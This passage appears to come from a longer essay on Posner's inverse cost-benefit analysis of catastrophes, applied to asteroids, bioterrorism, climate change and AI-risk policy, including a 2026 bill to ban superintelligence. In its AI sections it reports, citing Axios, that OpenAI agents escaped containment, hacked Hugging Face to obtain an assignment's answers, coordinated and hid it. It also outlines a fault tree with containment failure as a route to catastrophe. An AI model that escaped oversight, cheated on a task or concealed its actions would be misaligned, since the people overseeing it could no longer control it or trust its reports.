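The same algebra supports Posner's defence that he needs only orders of magnitude. More spending is worthwhile whenever a is greater than the implied probability divided by the real one. For the two-kilometre asteroid, that ratio is about 1 in 3,000, so NASA's budget was too small unless doubling it would have reduced the danger by less than about 0.02 percent. For bioterrorism, using Parson's guesses, the ratio is between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000, so a small a would also be enough to justify more spending. If the real probability were only ten times the implied one, the evidence of underspending would be much weaker.

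The formula assumes that the danger falls smoothly as spending rises, but Posner himself pointed out that it may not. For example, the $2 billion a year might cut the chance of a biological attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, after which nothing more can be done. The remaining expected cost would be $100 billion a year, but spending more would still be a waste. It might even be dangerous, because every new scientist or guard in a biodefence laboratory is another person who could steal a pathogen.

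The search for asteroids has a similar limit, since astronomers need to find each one only once. According to the physicist Boslough (2016), two decades of surveys would already have found any ten-kilometre asteroid on a collision course, though some smaller ones that could kill billions remain undiscovered. Posner was right that the search deserved more money, but it never needed close to $12 billion a year.

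### What counts as spending

Bailey objects that Posner leaves out most of what society spends. The $2 billion for biodefence excludes intelligence work, military action against terrorists, medical research and the communications systems that would warn people of an epidemic. Bailey guesses that counting all of it would raise the implied probability to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which is much harder to call too low.

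He has a point, but his numbers are too generous. With a loss of $1 quadrillion, a probability of 1 in 10,000 implies spending $100 billion a year, and 1 in 1,000 implies $1 trillion, well over the American defence budget at the time. Most of that money also serves other purposes. If money for armies and hospitals counts as spending against a biological attack, the other losses it prevents must count too.

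The objection works better for global warming. Posner puts the loss from abrupt warming at about $67 trillion for the United States and yearly spending at about $1.7 billion, which implies a probability of 1 in 39,000. (The book mistakenly gives 1 in 388,000, the figure Bailey also heard in the lecture.) Parson finds that Posner counted spending on climate science but left out about $3 billion for energy technology. The implied probability rises to about 1 in 10,000 a year when that money is included and the disaster is moved a few decades into the future. Parson thinks this is close to the true probability, so spending might be about right or at most ten times too low. With a gap that small, the method cannot show that the government is spending too little.

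### Can the method survive its own doubts?

Heinzerling argues that Posner undermines the method he defends. In the abstract of her review, published by the Center for Effective Government, she proposes splitting the book into a fine study of catastrophic risk and the limits of fashionable analysis, and a disappointing attempt to rescue that analysis. She thinks Posner should give up the calculation, rather than try to repair it, because the probabilities are unknowable and people dispute how much the future matters.

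The accelerator case strongly supports her view. Parson concludes that the calculation helps frame the question but does not answer it, because the real choice is between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge. Another review, Slate's *Risky Business*, makes a similar point about terrorism, arguing that experts cannot settle the dispute between liberty and security with numbers because it is a dispute over values.

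The example of the two-kilometre asteroid is evidence against her view. Even with Posner's lowest value of life, $50,000, the 1.5 billion deaths would cost $75 trillion and the expected loss would be $300 million a year, 75 times NASA's asteroid budget. The calculation settles that question despite a fortyfold uncertainty about the value of a life. Posner's doubts about his numbers undermine the calculation only where a plausible change in them would reverse the decision.

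In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2014) argue that even with better estimates, society cannot assess catastrophes one at a time, because preventing one is a large project that changes the case for preventing the others. Suppose that four precautions each cost 30 percent of national income and that each, considered alone, is worth the price. Together they would cost 120 percent of national income, more than the country could pay. Each precaution it buys also leaves it poorer and makes the next harder to afford, so assessing them separately can lead to a plan that is far from the best.

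In a summary of the article, the American Economic Association uses asteroid defence to illustrate how each possible catastrophe is a background risk that affects which other risks are worth taking. If a plague had a 1 in 100 chance of ending civilisation each year, there would be only a 60 percent chance that anyone was left in fifty years to benefit from an asteroid defence. The defence would be worth more if governments also dealt with the plague.

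Posner does treat his four risks separately, but the cost side of this objection hardly applies to an asteroid search, which costs so little of the national income that it barely reduces what is left for everything else. The cost side matters far more for deep cuts in emissions or a worldwide ban on a line of research.

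## Artificial intelligence in the book and in later policy arguments

Posner's book includes artificial intelligence in its opening survey of dangers, but it is not one of the four cases the book analyses. *Posner’s Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a hostile libertarian review in Mises Daily, quotes the main passage. Posner worries that "superintelligent robots" could "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us" and suppress any revolt by controlling people's minds, as the machines do in the film *The Matrix*. Writers on AI now call such a system a superintelligence, meaning one far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

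Posner set the danger from AI aside because, by Parson's account, he thought it would take decades of scientific advance to become a real threat, as would self-replicating nanomachines. In January 2005 Peter McCluskey, reviewing the book on his blog Bayesian Investor, was "disappointed" that AI got so little attention. He guessed instead that Posner said little about it because an expert in law and economics had little to offer on what was mostly an engineering problem.

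Posner's other views weaken the argument from timing. Discounting at 4 percent a year reduces a loss thirty years away to about 31 percent of its size, and discounting at 1 percent, the rate he leans towards, reduces it to about 74 percent. Both reductions are small compared with the 3,000-fold gap he found between NASA's asteroid budget and the expected loss. A more convincing reason would have been that nobody in 2004 knew which precaution to fund.

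Two of those decades have passed, and AI systems have begun to cause trouble outside their developers' control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get the answers to an assignment, which is far less serious than enslaving humanity, but Posner's reason for leaving AI out of his analysis would be much harder to defend today.

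### Who cites Posner, and for what

Writers on AI risk cite Posner, but they often take little from his book. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) named it as one of three serious books on existential risks, meaning those that could destroy humanity's future. He noted that John Leslie, in one of the other books, put the chance of humanity failing to survive the next five centuries at 30 percent, and that Martin Rees, in the other, thought the odds of surviving this century no better than even. Posner, he wrote, "offers no numerical estimate" but calls the risk "significant". Here Bostrom credits Posner with raising the subject but leaves out his method, which Posner designed for cases where nobody has an estimate.

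Posner's 2008 chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that also contains a chapter on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The editors evidently thought the subjects belonged together, but the shared volume is not evidence that either chapter influenced the other.

Barrett and Baum (2016) cite Posner in a footnote to *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They discuss researchers who want a mathematical proof that a system's goals are safe before anyone launches it, and describe this demand as in the spirit of the precautionary principle. In the footnote, they refer readers to Posner and Sunstein on that principle but do not mention that both men criticised it. Their model does not draw on Posner's calculations.

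Recent economic work makes somewhat more use of Posner. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, credits Posner and Jason Matheny with using the value of life to argue that people would pay a lot to avoid such risks. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, call the book "one precedent" for using standard cost-benefit analysis to justify more spending. Both papers cite Posner for the method, but only in a sentence and a footnote, and neither calculation uses inverse cost-benefit analysis or a safety margin.

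*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, reaches the conclusions closest to Posner's. It recommends that American agencies apply cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks, including AI, and rejects the precautionary principle partly because it gives officials no way to decide which precautions to take or how much to spend on them. Posner makes essentially the same objection, but Phillips-Robins cites him mainly to illustrate a danger in cost-benefit analysis. If extinction costs $600 trillion or more, even a far-fetched scenario involving a particle accelerator can outweigh every ordinary benefit. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to support any such calculation with a plausible written argument.

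### How much to spend

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and they assume a world population of nine billion or fewer, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

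They then list precautions costing less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They judge that together these would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. With their preferred figures (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 percent), the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

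The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claiming that the precautions would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment explains the claim but gives no evidence for it. On their most cautious assumptions, the precautions would cost more than they are worth if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points.

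AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total, although AI contributes more than half of the estimated risk. Posner's method of working backwards from the spending is useful here if one applies it to the reduction in risk that the money buys. If a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade. On Ord's estimate of about 1 percent a decade for AI, the programme has to remove only about 0.15 percent of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller would need it to remove about 15 percent, which is far more doubtful. Anyone who puts the risk below 1 in 65,000 should reject the programme even if it worked perfectly, at least on these cautious figures. People whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten or more can therefore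 still agree on this budget.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks a more ambitious question: what is the best amount to spend on AI risk? His rule is

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of national income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. This is the marginal test that Parson found missing from Posner's method. Jones takes $10 million as the value of an average American's remaining life, or about 180 years of consumption. Even if η is only 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the product is 1.8 percent.

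In his main case, AI carries a one-off 1 percent risk of extinction about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, as a share of national income |
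|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| At most a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent, but small risks and ineffective spending made it zero in a third of the runs. With his other main assumptions unchanged, spending is not worthwhile if the risk is below roughly 0.3 percent.

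He considers a 1 percent risk conservative, because the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Surveys are a poor basis for such estimates, however. Shulman and Thornley, who also cite one, acknowledge that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded. The assumption about how much extinction risk each dollar removes has even less support, since nobody has measured it.

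The two cost-benefit arguments lead to very different budgets. Jones's average of 8.1 percent would be about $2.3 trillion a year for the United States, while Shulman and Thornley's AI programme costs at most $1 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley price a list of projects that governments could start now, whereas Jones assumes that more spending keeps reducing the risk along a smooth curve. No safety laboratory could absorb $2 trillion a year, but spending in Jones's sense can include lost output. He compares it with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income, mostly by limiting economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. On that view, deliberately slowing AI development also counts as spending, because some of AI's benefits would be delayed or lost.

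### The benefits of going ahead

Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argues that those benefits justify the risk. He is responding to Bostrom, who had urged delay until someone works out how to control a superintelligence. Agar agrees that nobody has a solution yet, but he distinguishes unsolved problems that people have good reason to expect to solve from those that they don't. His example of the first kind is building a car battery with a range of 600 kilometres, which engineers could not do in 2016, and his example of the second is bringing a live Tyrannosaurus from the past. Agar places the control of AI in the first group because he expects the first machines able to act for themselves to be clumsy, giving programmers many chances to correct them. He also expects numerous AI systems to restrain any that turn hostile.

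Agar compares accepting the remaining danger to going for a morning jog, which briefly raises the risk of a heart attack but is worth it for most healthy people. His main example of a benefit is machine learning that finds the right treatment for each cancer. His argument is cost-benefit reasoning, though he doesn't cite Posner or give any numbers, and it depends on his judgement that disaster is "very improbable".

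The comparison with jogging is weak. A jogger chooses to risk one life and can consult medical statistics. A superintelligence might kill many people, most of whom did not choose the risk and have no such statistics to consult. Delay also postpones a cancer treatment rather than preventing it, although patients will die in the meantime. The evidence so far is mixed on Agar's forecast about clumsy machines. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, people found out and could respond, as he predicted. But Axios also reports that the agents coordinated and tried to hide it, which counts against his hope that AI systems will keep each other in check.

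Agar's emphasis on medicine matters for Posner's safety margin because the margin gives no reason for extra caution about a technology that saves lives. In earlier work on how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth, Jones similarly found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Anyone applying a margin would have to distinguish between uses of AI, which is difficult when the same general-purpose system writes advertisements and designs drugs.

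### Is there a probability at all?

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, doubts that anyone can supply the probability on which these arguments depend. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. Phillips-Robins replies that officials cannot avoid giving an answer, because any decision about AI, including doing nothing, is a bet, and they will bet better if they state the odds. Sunstein denies that such implied odds amount to knowledge, and notes that an observer could also infer odds from the behaviour of his two dogs.

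Barrett and Baum's model helps to explain why estimates differ so much. It is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how separate failures combine into an accident. Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Someone builds an AI system that can begin the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to give the system safe goals fail.
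5. The system does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from causing harm.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, but if the conditions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance of catastrophe would be 53 percent. At 50 percent each it would be 1 in 64, and at 10 percent each, 1 in a million. Moderate disagreements about each condition can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the chance of catastrophe, though people can use the model to see which conditions they disagree about.

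Where the range of possible outcomes is known, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which resembles Posner's method. If some use of AI would cost society $500 million and bring benefits of anywhere from $600 million to $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake whatever the probabilities. Break-even analysis fails when the possible harms include extinction and the possible benefits are also vast. Maximin doesn't clearly help either, since Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would forfeit "extraordinary gains". He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. For superintelligence both amounts may be very large, in which case comparing them can't show which policy is better without some idea of the odds.

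### Putting the burden on developers

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would restrict AI development without first requiring an estimate of those odds. According to their summary, it would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

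The pause resembles the strong precautionary principle, since work stops until developers can satisfy a regulator. The ban goes further. The senator's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it permanent, so on that description even proof of safety would not lift it. In March, a draft bill on data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quoted a milder demand by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. They wanted a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, along with strong public support. Unlike the Wingspread Declaration, their demand specifies a standard of proof.

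Posner's complaint about vagueness applies to the bill's definition of its target, though Sanders and Casar do not cite him in their summary. One test is whether a system can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a range the definition does not specify. A system could pass that test and still fall well short of superintelligence in the usual sense. The other test, whether a system can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, describes the danger more directly but is much harder to check safely.

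A supporter of the ban need not know the probability of disaster, but must believe it is high enough to justify the ban's cost. Inverse cost-benefit analysis can calculate how high that is. Suppose, hypothetically, that the ban removed the whole danger but cost Americans $1 trillion a year in lost benefits. At $10 million a life, the death of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, so the ban would break even at a yearly probability of about 1 in 3,300. Ord's estimate of 10 percent a century is about 1 in 950 a year, well above that threshold, so the ban would be justified. If the lost benefits were $10 trillion a year, the threshold would be about 1 in 330, and the ban would not be justified on Ord's estimate.

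People who expect superintelligence soon often expect it to transform medicine and the economy as well as to endanger everyone, so they tend to see both more danger in AI and more to lose from a ban. A sceptic who expects neither has little reason to support the ban, but would also lose little from it. The ban would also remove only part of the danger if laboratories abroad carried on, which is why the bill directs the government to seek international agreements. If the ban removed only a tenth of the danger, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it would be ten times higher.

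Better evidence about the danger would make such calculations less speculative, and economists have looked for a rule that would produce it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that a tax on the harm AI might do, similar to what Posner favoured for greenhouse gases, falls short of the best outcome because developers disagree about the risk and regulators cannot observe what they believe. They propose that a regulator either allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. Such trials have the same appeal as Posner's advice to postpone the Brookhaven upgrade. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, objects that trials are poorly suited to general-purpose AI models, because nobody can credibly identify the costs of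 a wrong decision about a system with so many possible uses. A trial also lets regulators correct a mistake only if the system stays contained during the trial, and OpenAI's agents did not stay contained.
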